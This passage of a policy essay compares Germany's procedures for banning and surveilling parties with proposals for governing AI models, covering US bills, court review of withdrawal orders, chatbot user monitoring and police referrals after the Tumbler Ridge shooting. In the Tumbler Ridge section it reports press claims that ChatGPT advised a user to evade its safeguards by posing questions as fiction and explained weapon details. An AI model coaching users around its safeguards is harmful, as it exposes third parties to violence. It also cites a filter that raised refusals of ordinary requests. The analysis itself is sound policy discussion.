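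His government will now cast Saxony-Anhalt's four votes in the Bundesrat, one of the three bodies that could apply for a ban. It may also gain access to the evidence for a ban. *IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss* (Knauth, 2026) reports that at a meeting of interior ministers on 4 December, a journalist asked whether the intelligence services could still share information with an AfD interior minister in the state. The federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, replied that they already work on a "need to know" basis. The meeting ended without a joint decision on the AfD.

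The state premiers moved faster. Hendrik Wüst, the Christian Democratic premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, proposed a joint federal and state working group two days after the election. By mid-September seven premiers were open to the idea, according to *Sieben Länderchefs wollen Bund-Länder-AG für AfD-Verbotsprüfung* (2026). On the day the AfD took office in Saxony-Anhalt, news broke of a formal motion in the Bundesrat, which Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Bundesländer wollen Aussichten für AfD-Verbot prüfen* (2026) attributes to ten states. The Bremen government considers a majority for the motion "safe," according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Mehrere Bundesländer wollen Aussichten für AfD-Verbot prüfen* (2026). The working group would examine a ban and other measures, with no outcome fixed in advance, and report by November 2027.

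Even if all goes smoothly, a ruling is years away. The second case against the NPD took a little over three years from application to judgment. If the working group reported on time, the Bundesrat applied in early 2028 and the judges took as long as they did then, they would rule in 2031, after the next federal election, which is due by early 2029.

### Should the AfD's rivals apply?

Supporters of an application point out that it does not itself ban the party. It puts the evidence before the only judges who can rule on it and gives the AfD a chance to answer. Without an application, other politicians can keep calling the party unconstitutional for years without having to prove it. Tim Klüssendorf, the general secretary of the Social Democrats, adds that anyone who thinks arguments alone can beat the AfD risks being swept away by it. The party now controls a state's police, and the court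 may face a stronger opponent with each year of delay.

Cem Özdemir, the Green premier of Baden-Württemberg, and Boris Pistorius, the Social Democratic defence minister, want to start proceedings against only the ethnic nationalist part of the AfD, focusing on the branches in Thuringia, Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt and Brandenburg. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* quotes them as calling this legally possible, backed by evidence and required by the constitution. A partial ban would leave most AfD voters elsewhere with their party. But it would apply where the party is strongest, and in Saxony-Anhalt it would dissolve the elected premier's party. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has not ruled out the idea, though he considers the hurdles "very, very high."

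Opponents of a ban also have a good case. Boris Rhein, the premier of Hesse, warns that proceedings could take years and still fail, as a first attempt against the NPD did in 2003. Three judges blocked that case because the state had informants in the party's leadership. The AfD could present a failed case as proof of its good conduct. The Bavarian premier, Markus Söder, fears making the party a martyr. Frauke Rostalski, a law professor on the German Ethics Council, objects that established parties would rather exclude the AfD from competition than answer it, and that a ban would not remove the worries about migration, the economy and crime that attract its voters. In an INSA poll for the newspaper Bild in May 2026, 47 percent of respondents opposed a ban and 38 percent supported one.

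Rostalski's point about competition is the most troubling, because the AfD's rivals would gain so much from a ban. Banning the whole AfD would remove 39 of the 83 members of Saxony-Anhalt's parliament and about a quarter of the Bundestag, if the party's members lost their seats as the Socialist Reich Party's did.

The applicants' self-interest is less reason to distrust a verdict, which six judges with nothing to gain would have to agree to, than to distrust the choice of target and timing. It can make applicants too eager to act, but it can just as easily stop them from acting. Politicians are unlikely to ask for a ban on a party whose votes they need, however dangerous it is, and the secret votes for Siegmund suggest that some of the AfD's competitors already prefer to work with it.

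A working group that gathers evidence before anyone commits to an application reduces this problem somewhat, especially if it includes constitutional lawyers and other outsiders, as Wüst proposed. It would help more if the group published its evidence, including any in the AfD's favor. Otherwise, governments run by rival parties will investigate the AfD and then use their own findings to decide whether to accuse it.

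### Companies as judges in their own cases

AI companies enforce their own rules and usually hear the appeals too, so their process is more like that of the governments in Loewenstein's survey than the German procedure. Much of this is reasonable, because a company understands its own model and can act at once.

But companies have interests of their own. They may give a profitable business customer more benefit of the doubt than an anonymous user with an awkward research topic. The large developers also forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones, so an outsider can't always tell whether a company closed an account to protect the public or its market share.

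Outside review, already used in social media, is a partial remedy. Meta finances an oversight board through a separate trust, and the board can overrule the company's decisions about individual posts. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users of large platforms can take a dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision does not bind the platform. AI companies could let a similar body review account closures. They refuse far too many requests for anyone to review each one, but a refusal harms a user much less than losing an account that holds years of work.

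Withdrawing a whole model is a much bigger decision, because it affects every user, and most have done nothing wrong. A company may withdraw its own product for any reason or none. When a government orders the withdrawal, it takes a lawful tool away from people who never chose to give it up. The US government's restriction on two Anthropic models in June 2026 took effect before a contested court case could have finished.

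### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have since proposed to give the government a standing power of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer, compares three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table lists their distinctive provisions and what these imply about who decides.

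| Proposal | Distinctive provisions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Officials would have no fixed federal standard to apply when they block a model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | The developer must first satisfy officials |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Officials gather evidence themselves, and courts hear injured people's claims |

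The MONITOR Act would change who suffers if officials do nothing. Delay keeps a model off the market if its developer needs approval, but leaves it available if officials only have the power to block it. Requiring approval suits open-weight models better than models that a company can switch off later. It also means officials can put pressure on a company they dislike by delaying its approval, without accusing it of anything.

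Without binding standards, a regulator under the FRONTIER Act would have more discretion to decide which models are dangerous. The legislators of the 1930s gave governments the same discretion when they avoided defining a subversive party. A developer trying to comply and a judge reviewing a block would both have less guidance.

The SAFE AI Act would probably produce the best evidence, because evaluators inside a company can see how it builds and tests a model. Outside assessors already work in some companies by agreement. The Act's liability rule would also let a new kind of applicant, someone harmed by a model, sue the developer without waiting for an official to act. But this works only after the harm, and the rule covers unintended model behavior, which leaves most deliberate misuse to other laws. The limits on capability growth are the least targeted of the proposals, since they could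 restrict a developer without a finding that any particular model is dangerous. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

A developer that objects to a blocking order could normally challenge it in court under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Judges ask whether the agency followed the law and had adequate reasons. They interpret the statute themselves but usually defer to the agency on technical facts. The order stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. An AI developer would therefore be in the position of a German association, which is already banned when it sues, rather than that of a German party.

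Under the same act, staff who investigate or prosecute a case in a formal hearing may not help decide it. But the rule exempts the agency's leaders, and it exempts applications for a first licence, which a request to approve a new model would closely resemble. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, and the president can fire its secretary at will. A president could press the department to block a model from a company that had offended him, or to approve one from a friendly company, and the separation of roles might not prevent either.

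### An order to withdraw a model

Suppose government testers find that a chatbot can guide untrained people through most of the steps of making a pathogen, and the company thinks the tests are wrong. An arrangement that keeps applicant, investigator and judge apart could work like this (the deadlines are only illustrations):

1. A testing institute with its own budget runs the tests. It gives its full results to the regulator and the company on the same day, including any that favour the company. It cannot ask for an order.
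2. The company has two days to respond, for example by adding a filter or switching off the dangerous function.
3. If the regulator is not satisfied, it applies to a court and explains why a milder step would fail. Rival developers may send the institute evidence, but they may not apply.
4. A judge on call can suspend the function, or in the worst case the model, for seven days. The regulator must show that waiting would probably allow irreversible harm.
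5. Within those seven days a panel hears the company, the regulator and a lawyer for the model's users. It can continue the suspension, narrow it or lift it.
6. The panel decides within two months whether to order a withdrawal, and the losing side can appeal. If the panel misses the deadline, the suspension ends.

The regulator carries the burden of proof, as the applicant does in a German party case. Unlike Turkey's prosecutor, it is also politically responsible for deciding whether to apply. The institute has less reason to exaggerate the danger, because it does not have to defend an accusation. It could still understate the danger if it depended on companies for access to their models, so the law should guarantee that access.

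The panel probably shouldn't need a supermajority to suspend one function for a short time. A mistake would inconvenience people for a week, and the earlier arithmetic shows how many real dangers a supermajority rule would let through. A permanent withdrawal harms users more, and by then the company has usually had time to reduce the danger, so requiring four votes out of five would be reasonable.

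For an open-weight model, review has to come before release, because an order to withdraw the model afterwards would achieve little. The developer would have to notify the regulator and wait for a set period. If the regulator did not go to court within that period, the developer could publish. This allows early review without letting officials block a release by failing to act.

### Whether courts are quick and expert enough

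The obvious objection to having courts decide is that judges are slow and know little about machine learning. Germany's Constitutional Court took almost five years to ban the Communist Party, and most AI models become obsolete much sooner. Even an unusually quick trial of seven months could span more than one generation of models. Judges who can't evaluate a biology test may believe whichever expert speaks more confidently, or defer to the government because the stakes frighten them.

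American merger law is encouraging on both points. Since the 1970s, companies planning a large merger have had to notify the government and normally wait thirty days. Officials can extend the review by asking for more information, but the Justice Department can stop the merger only by persuading a federal judge. The evidence consists largely of disputed economic forecasts, and generalist judges rule on it in months.

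The Justice Department sued to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner in November 2017. Donald Trump had promised to block the deal as a candidate, and as president he often attacked CNN, which Time Warner owned. The department denied that politics had played any part. Whatever its motives, it had to prove its economic case in open court, and in June 2018 the judge ruled for the companies. If the department had held the power to block the merger itself, the companies would have had to get its decision overturned.

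Unlike a merger, a model that is already helping someone make a weapon requires an immediate response. American drug law provides for similar emergencies. The government must normally offer a hearing before it withdraws a drug's approval, but the health secretary may suspend approval immediately if the drug is an imminent hazard, and must then offer a quick hearing. A secretary used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug, but it has rarely been used since. An AI law could let the head of the regulator suspend a model for a day or two if no judge was available. It should require that person to sign the order and defend it in court within days, which would give them a reason to be careful.

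Judges' lack of technical expertise is a smaller problem than it seems. Germany's Federal Patent Court has judges trained in science or engineering, who vote alongside the legally trained judges. A panel for AI cases could do the same and appoint its own experts. It would have to decide whether the institute followed its published methods, whether the results meet the legal threshold and whether a filter would be enough, but it would not have to design the tests. Judges make comparable decisions about medicines and aircraft.

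Secret evidence is harder to deal with, because a regulator can't describe in open court exactly how a model helps to make a pathogen. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already rules quickly on secret applications, and it approves nearly all of them. It usually hears only the government, though since 2015 it has been able to call on independent lawyers in significant cases. An AI panel that heard only the regulator would probably approve nearly every request too. The company's lawyers, or independent ones with security clearance, would need to see all the evidence and be free to challenge it, even if the published judgment left out the dangerous details.

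## Finding the dangerous few: surveillance of parties and of AI users

A court can only weigh evidence that somebody has collected. A party that intends to abolish elections seldom says so, and someone who wants to make a nerve agent has even less reason to, so the state or a company has to look for evidence, usually in secret. In doing so, it also learns a great deal about people who pose no threat. Germany has monitored its political parties this way since 1950, with mixed results.

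### Germany's grades of observation

Germany's domestic intelligence service watches parties and movements that may be hostile to the democratic order. Each of the sixteen states also has its own service. Because the Gestapo had combined spying with arrests, West Germany kept the two apart. Intelligence officers cannot arrest anyone, search a home or force anyone to answer questions.

How closely they may watch a party depends on how much they already know about it. In a test case, officers look for grounds for suspicion and may read only what is public, such as speeches, programmes and posts. Once they have solid indications of anti-democratic aims, the party becomes a suspected case. They may then recruit informants inside it, follow its members and, under further conditions, intercept their messages. A party becomes a confirmed extremist organisation when the service considers the suspicion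 proved. The permitted methods stay the same, but officers can justify the more intrusive ones more easily. (The label also does political damage, which is one reason the AfD is fighting its classification in court.)

Officers must find public grounds for suspicion before they may monitor anything private. An AI company's filter works in the opposite order, scanning private conversations to identify suspicious users.

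The grades have not stopped the service from monitoring ordinary politicians. For years it kept a file on Bodo Ramelow, a trade unionist and Left party politician who became premier of Thuringia in 2014. The file drew mostly on public sources. The Federal Administrative Court approved this monitoring in 2010, but the Federal Constitutional Court ruled it unlawful in 2013 because nothing suggested that Ramelow himself opposed the democratic order.

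### The informants in the NPD

In early 2001 the federal government, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat asked the Constitutional Court to ban the NPD. The case collapsed a year later, shortly before the hearing, when the judges learned that Wolfgang Frenz, a senior NPD man in North Rhine-Westphalia whom they planned to question, had worked for the intelligence services. The applicants had quoted his antisemitic writings as evidence against the party. About 30 of the roughly 200 members of the party's national and state executives later turned out to be informants.

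On 18 March 2003 four of the seven judges wanted to continue the case against the NPD. But any decision against a party needs six votes, so the other three could end the case. They argued mainly that a party on trial must be able to plan its defence without the state listening in, and that a court cannot judge a party's character if the state's paid informants may have shaped it. The four replied that nobody had shown that the informants steered the NPD, and that the court should have investigated this before giving up. The court never decided whether the party was unconstitutional.

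The three judges were right that evidence loses its value when the accuser may have helped create it. But under their rule, the more thoroughly a state infiltrates a party, the safer that party is from a ban. To avoid this problem in the second case, the states withdrew their informants from the NPD's leadership in 2012 and based the new application on public material. The court accepted that evidence in 2017, and the application failed only because the party was too weak to achieve its aims. Secret sources had told officials more about the NPD but provided little that a court could use.

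Informants can also strengthen the groups they report on. Tino Brandt, a neo-Nazi organiser in Thuringia, received about 200,000 marks from the state's intelligence service between 1994 and 2001, and said he put the money into the movement. Three members of the network he led went underground in 1998 and formed the National Socialist Underground, which murdered ten people.

### Checking 3.5 million people

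In January 1972 Chancellor Willy Brandt and the state premiers extended the search for enemies of the constitution from parties to applicants for public jobs. Their agreement, known as the decree on radicals, required everyone in public service to stand up for the free democratic basic order at all times. Membership of an organisation hostile to that order put a person's loyalty in doubt. The worry was reasonable, since hostile judges and officials had helped to undo the Weimar Republic. But the German civil service also included teachers, postal workers and train drivers, and public employers routinely sent applicants' names to the intelligence service to ask what it had on file.

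By the usual estimates, the authorities checked about 3.5 million people before Bavaria became the last state to end routine checks in 1991. They rejected around 1,250 applicants and dismissed about 260 employees, or roughly one person for every 2,300 checked. These figures leave out an unknown number of students who stayed away from a meeting or a petition because a future employer might hear about it. Willy Brandt later called the decree a mistake.

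Most of those denied work were on the left, and many belonged to the German Communist Party (DKP), which was founded in 1968 and which no court has ever banned. Only the Constitutional Court may declare a party unconstitutional, but under the decree a school authority could treat membership as a reason to refuse someone work. The Constitutional Court allowed this in 1975. The state could thus punish people for belonging to a party without having to prove that the party was unconstitutional.

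Dorothea Vogt, who taught German and French at a secondary school in Lower Saxony, belonged to the DKP and ran as one of its candidates. The authorities suspended her in 1986 and then dismissed her, although nobody had complained about her lessons. In *Vogt v. Germany* (1995) the European Court of Human Rights ruled by ten votes to nine that Germany had violated her freedom of expression and of association. The majority accepted that a state with Germany's history may demand loyalty from its officials. It objected that Germany demanded the same absolute loyalty from every official, whatever the job, and that dismissal was a very harsh penalty for a teacher with few other possible employers. It also pointed out that the DKP was legal. Vogt had got her job back by then, because Lower Saxony had abolished the decree in 1990.

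The authorities had treated her membership as a substitute for evidence of what she did in the classroom. They could easily check membership for millions of people, whereas watching how each teacher taught would have taken far more work.

### How AI companies watch their users

AI companies also screen all their users to find the few who may be dangerous. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its automatic systems look for users who seem to be planning to harm others and send their conversations to a small team of reviewers, who can close the account. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, they may tell the police. The company said it did not refer people who threatened only themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

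Companies keep suspicious conversations longer than ordinary ones. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic deleted a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deleted it, but it could keep a chat that broke its rules for up to two years, and the scores its filters had assigned for up to seven. Anthropic now also reserves the right to require identity checks, which make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name.

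The same monitoring also finds political activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reported that the company had closed a group of accounts promoting a fake think tank. The ban is easy to defend because the operators had hidden their Russian origins, but reviewers had to read and judge political writing before deciding on it.

Referrals sometimes work. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report, describes a 25-year-old Florida man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month. OpenAI informed the FBI. In May 2026 federal agents passed two months of his ChatGPT messages to the local sheriff, whose officers visited the woman and found that he had been harassing her by phone and text. She had kept screenshots of what he sent her, which gave the officers evidence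 beyond the chats. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The Canadian Press (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, reported that five of the dead were students at the local secondary school.

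OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The company's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automatic system flagged the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her but did not tell the police, because they did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral.

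Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm that sues technology companies, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account. Some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI confirmed to the press that staff had considered a referral (CP24, 2026).

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but OpenAI discovered her second account only after her name became public. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, writes that she used various accounts after the ban. OpenAI had banned a user who worried its staff without telling anyone who could check on her, and then lost track of her.

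Her conversations with the chatbot are known mainly from press reports. The Canadian Press cites a report in the magazine *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and advised her to get round its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a later media report alleging that it also told her how to assemble and use 3D-printed weapon accessories. If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI failed both by staying silent and by letting its model answer such requests. If the model had refused, she would have been denied that help without anyone reporting her.

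No one can say whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have had eight months to act, but they might have received violent fantasies with no named victim or date, and they would have needed lawful grounds to do more than knock on the user's door.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary wrote that reviewers now recognize that a user may be dangerous without ever mentioning a target, a method or a time, and that the company would report the June 2025 account under the new rules. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of returning users. In October 2026 it announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. It also gave no breakdown, so outsiders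 cannot tell how many of the referrals involved dangerous people. OpenAI plans to publish a community safety report in 2027, which could provide this information.

OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks to everyone, whatever their age or reason for asking, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). This will make ChatGPT less useful to historians and journalists, but nobody has to read their conversations to enforce the limit.

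### What Canada proposes

Canada had not passed a law in response by early December 2026. The government had introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June. A parliamentary committee was still hearing witnesses and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains that the bill relies on public disclosure and would not oblige a chatbot company to report a dangerous user. Companies would have to publish safety plans with their policies and statistics. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, they would also have to describe any procedure for alerting the police to a risk of death or serious injury, and disclose how often they use it. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, could issue guidance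 on when to contact the police.

A stricter rule applies inside the conversation. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or seriously harm somebody, the chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. DLA Piper considers this rule almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. For users who have violent thoughts but no plan, it looks like a better first step than a police visit, and a mistake only interrupts an innocent person's conversation.

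British Columbia wants to go further. In July, *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Strickland, 2026) reported that the province was planning legal action against OpenAI for failing to notify the police. The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor quoted by The Canadian Press, thinks existing offences and the new bill will be enough.

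### A million false alarms

Looser referral criteria will catch more people like Van Rootselaar, but also more people who would never hurt anyone. How many more depends mostly on how rare real plotters are. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and 1,000 of them are planning to kill somebody. A filter flags 90 percent of the plotters and 0.1 percent of everyone else.

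- It catches 1,000 × 0.9 = 900 plotters.
- It also flags 999,999,000 × 0.001, or about a million people who are planning nothing.

The filter correctly clears 99.9 percent of innocent users, but only about one flagged user in 1,100 is a plotter. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When almost everyone is harmless, even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

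The obvious remedy is to have people read the flagged chats before anyone calls the police. The table shows two ways of doing this. Lenient reviewers refer 80 percent of the real plotters they see to the police, along with 1 percent of the innocent users. Strict reviewers refer 40 percent of the plotters and 0.05 percent of the innocent users.

| Who decides on referral | Plotters reported | Innocent people reported | Share of reports that are right | Plotters missed |
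|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter alone | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 100 |
| Filter, then lenient reviewers | 720 | about 10,000 | 7% | 280 |
| Filter, then strict reviewers | 360 | about 500 | 42% | 640 |

Review makes police follow-up feasible, because the police could not investigate a million people but could visit 10,000 across many countries. However, reviewers also dismiss some plotters whom the filter had found, and stricter reviewers dismiss more. A company that wants nearly all its referrals to be right will eventually miss somebody like Van Rootselaar.

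At ten minutes per chat, reviewing a million chats takes about 167,000 hours, or the working year of roughly a hundred people, which a large AI company can easily afford. The loss of privacy matters more than the wages, because strangers read the private conversations of a million innocent people whether the reviewers are lenient or strict.

The table overstates how well review works, because it is based on the assumption that reviewers and the filter make different mistakes. In practice both see the same words, so both may flag a novelist's murder scene as a real plot, or clear a plotter who says he is writing a novel.

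Real error rates may also be worse. In early 2025, Anthropic tested a filter for questions about chemical and biological weapons and found that it raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, nearly four times the invented rate of false alarms. An unnecessary police visit is worse than the nuisance of an unnecessary refusal, because it can frighten a family or end somebody's career.

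### Should a company have to tell the police?

The case for reporting is strongest once a company has already seen the threat. OpenAI's reviewers did not need new surveillance powers to know about Van Rootselaar, because they already had her messages. VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* sets out the principle that someone who has special knowledge of a serious threat and can address it may have a legal duty to act.

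American law developed this duty for therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student in California, told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist informed the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. According to Lawfare, 29 states now impose a duty to warn or protect, and another 17 permit therapists to disclose a threat.

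A therapist, though, has talked to the patient for hours and can ask another question, while an AI company's reviewer has only a transcript from a stranger who may be joking or writing a screenplay. A therapist also decides case by case for a few dozen patients, but a company would have to apply the duty to everyone its filter flags. In the original case, the police knew about Poddar and released him, so a warning does not guarantee anyone's safety.

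Some evidence suggests that the duty can backfire. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states in a 2014 study and found that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised homicides by about 5 percent, perhaps because dangerous patients stopped confiding in their therapists or therapists avoided treating them. An effect this large is hard to believe, since few killers are in therapy, and states that pass such laws may differ in other ways. But chatbot users could plausibly stop confiding too. People who would never act on their violent thoughts may stop mentioning them, as may the few who would, and the company would then lose the warning signs it was looking for.

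Fear of surveillance also affects people with nothing to hide. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell by about a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013. Some of the fall may have come from readers losing interest in the subject for other reasons, although articles on less sensitive topics did not show the same fall. A student who wants to understand a massacre now has a similar reason not to ask a chatbot about it.

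An innocent person can also find it hard to recover from a report. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor, and Google's automatic filter flagged the picture as child abuse. Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account.

The Canadian bill has attracted this criticism even without a duty to report. The Epoch Times opinion piece *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the bill does not define an appropriate crisis service, which could presumably include the police. It also objects to requiring companies to disclose their criteria for contacting the police. That requirement seems more useful than threatening, since companies already report people and now choose what to reveal about it. The worry about companies' incentives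 is better founded, because a company that expects blame for every missed attack and none for a false alarm will report too many people.

A fair duty to report would therefore be narrow. It could apply only when a human reviewer has read the conversation and believes that the user intends to kill or seriously injure somebody. It could also protect a reviewer who decides in good faith not to report. Whether this duty would have covered Van Rootselaar's case is unclear, because OpenAI's staff disagreed about what they were reading. But it would at least keep the company's leaders from overruling employees who were convinced of the danger.

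### Bostrom's black ball

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that some dangers might be great enough to justify a million false alarms. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

His main example is a counterfactual. Building a nuclear bomb requires rare materials and a large industrial effort. Suppose that physicists had found in the 1930s that anyone could release the same energy with a piece of metal, some glass and a battery. Governments could not ban glass and batteries, and in a population of billions a few people would want to destroy a city. Bostrom's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

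1. If technology keeps advancing, it may at some point give very many people the means of mass destruction.
2. In any large population, a few people will use such means, whatever the punishment.
3. Punishing them afterwards does not help, so the state has to stop nearly all of them beforehand.
4. That would require surveillance of almost everybody, almost all the time, along with cooperation between states so that no country became a refuge.

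Bostrom sketches a surveillance system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings and flags anything suspicious to an officer, who can send help or the police. He estimates that this would cost less than 1 percent of the world's output. He does not recommend building it, and he admits that a tyrant could use it. But he argues that if someone invented a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such a system might be the only thing that could save civilisation.

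The argument is valid as far as it goes, and people who dismiss it usually just assert that no black ball exists, which nobody can prove. But the base-rate example shows a difficulty with its third step. A filter that catches 90 percent of plotters would be a great success against ordinary murder, but if each plotter could destroy a city, the ones it missed would ruin 100 cities. The watchers would have to catch nearly every plotter, so they would have to treat very faint signs as suspicious, which would produce more false alarms. With eight billion people under observation, an error rate of 0.1 percent already means eight million false alarms.

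Other critics point to the danger of the surveillance itself. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), written before Bostrom's paper, the economist Bryan Caplan noted that past totalitarian states weakened when their leaders died or when their citizens could compare them with freer neighbours. A world state with total surveillance could prevent both and might last indefinitely. Robin Hanson, another economist, replied to Bostrom that a single world government could make a fatal mistake, and no independent country would be left to avoid it. Bostrom can answer that a small risk of permanent tyranny is better than near-certain destruction. That is true if destruction is near certain, but people would have to choose before they knew whether it was.

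Applied to AI, the argument also implies more surveillance than its supporters may want. Monitoring chatbots would not stop someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer, so a government that took the reasoning seriously would have to watch private computers as well. It could also slow the release of the most dangerous capabilities or spend the money on vaccines, air filters and secure software. Bostrom discusses both kinds of measure and doubts that they would always be enough. These measures protect people without anyone reading their conversations, and a democracy that tried them first could still turn to surveillance later.

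### Narrower designs

The simplest way for a company to reduce false alarms is to look for fewer kinds of dangerous use. Many people write about violence, but very few ask how to make a particular virus more contagious. A filter that covered only such questions might wrongly flag one user in a million (another invented figure). Out of a billion users, that would be 1,000 people rather than a million. Universities could vouch for their virologists in advance, so that most of those 1,000 never reached a reviewer. The company could ask for identity documents only from people who want this kind of help, and let everyone else stay anonymous. Such a filter would have missed Van Rootselaar, because questions about shotguns are not rare. For threats like hers, the company would have to rely more on refusals and crisis services.

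Requiring warrants would keep the police from using chatbots as a general source of information. A company could hand over a user's chats only if a judge had approved the request, except where someone's life was in immediate danger. American law on stored electronic messages already has a similar exception, which lets a provider disclose messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency requires immediate disclosure. To prevent abuse, a judge could review each emergency disclosure within a few days. But a warrant requirement would not limit the company's own scanning, which is lawful partly because the company chooses to do it. If a government ordered the scanning, constitutional limits on searches could apply. One such limit is the protection against unreasonable search and seizure, which Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists among the rights the bill engages.

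Deleting records early limits what a hacker, a hostile government or a curious employee can find later. Under the German decree, an employer could ask about a student's politics only because somebody had written them down years before. But the police in Florida needed two months of messages to see that a man was making plans and not just venting. A reasonable compromise is to delete unflagged chats quickly and keep flagged ones for a few months, or until any investigation ends. If a reviewer clears a user, the flag should be deleted too. Keeping filter scores for seven years is harder to justify, because a score is only an automated estimate and the user usually has no way to dispute it.

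Companies offer notice less than any other protection. German law requires the authorities to notify people whose letters or calls they intercepted, once doing so no longer endangers the purpose of the surveillance. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights approved the system but warned that secret surveillance risks "undermining or even destroying democracy on the ground of defending it." An AI company could likewise tell users, perhaps three months later, that a person had read their chats and found nothing wrong. Many would be upset and some would leave, which would give the company a good reason to flag fewer people. It lacks that reason as long as users don't know their chats were read. The company could delay the notice if the police asked a judge for more time.

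Users who learn about a review can complain about their own case, but only totals show whether the system works. The Canadian bill would require companies to disclose how often they contact the police. It would be even more useful to disclose how many people's chats employees read and in how many referrals the police found a real threat. Companies would need the police to report back, which the police may be reluctant to do during an investigation. Without those results, the public can't tell how many of OpenAI's 200 referrals prevented attacks and how many frightened innocent people, such as novelists.

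## Choosing the measure, and whether it works

A government that has identified a dangerous party can ban it, but it can also cut off the party's public money, keep one of its politicians out of a town hall, or dissolve only its uniformed wing. These measures restrict citizens' freedom to very different degrees, and it is surprisingly hard to show that any of them makes a democracy safer.

### Cutting off a party's money

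The German parliament amended the Basic Law in 2017 to allow the withdrawal of a party's state funding, after the Constitutional Court had refused to ban the NPD. DW's *Top German court strips financing of extreme-right party* reports that the government and both houses of parliament applied in 2019 to use this power against the NPD. In January 2024 the judges unanimously excluded the party, by then renamed Die Heimat ("the homeland"), from state funding for six years, in the court's first ruling of this kind.

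The conditions for excluding a party from state funding are almost the same as for a ban. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024), the party must be working towards the abolition of the free democratic basic order in a significant and planned way, but it does not matter whether it could succeed. The judges pointed to Die Heimat's regional branches, youth organisation, recruitment on social media and links to other extremists. A lower threshold is reasonable because the party loses less than it would under a ban. It can still campaign, and its voters can still vote for it. The court answered the objection that parties should compete on equal terms by saying that the constitution guarantees equal opportunities only to parties that respect basic democratic principles.

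The ruling probably changed little. German parties receive public money only if they win at least 0.5 percent in a federal or European election, or 1 percent in a state election. The BBC's *German court ban on state funding for Heimat* (2024) notes that Die Heimat had won 0.1 percent in 2021 and had already lost its entitlement, although the ruling also ended its tax breaks. The ruling cannot have caused the party's decline, which came earlier. The measure would hurt a large party much more, but such a party also has more members and donors who could replace the money.

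### Keeping candidates off the ballot

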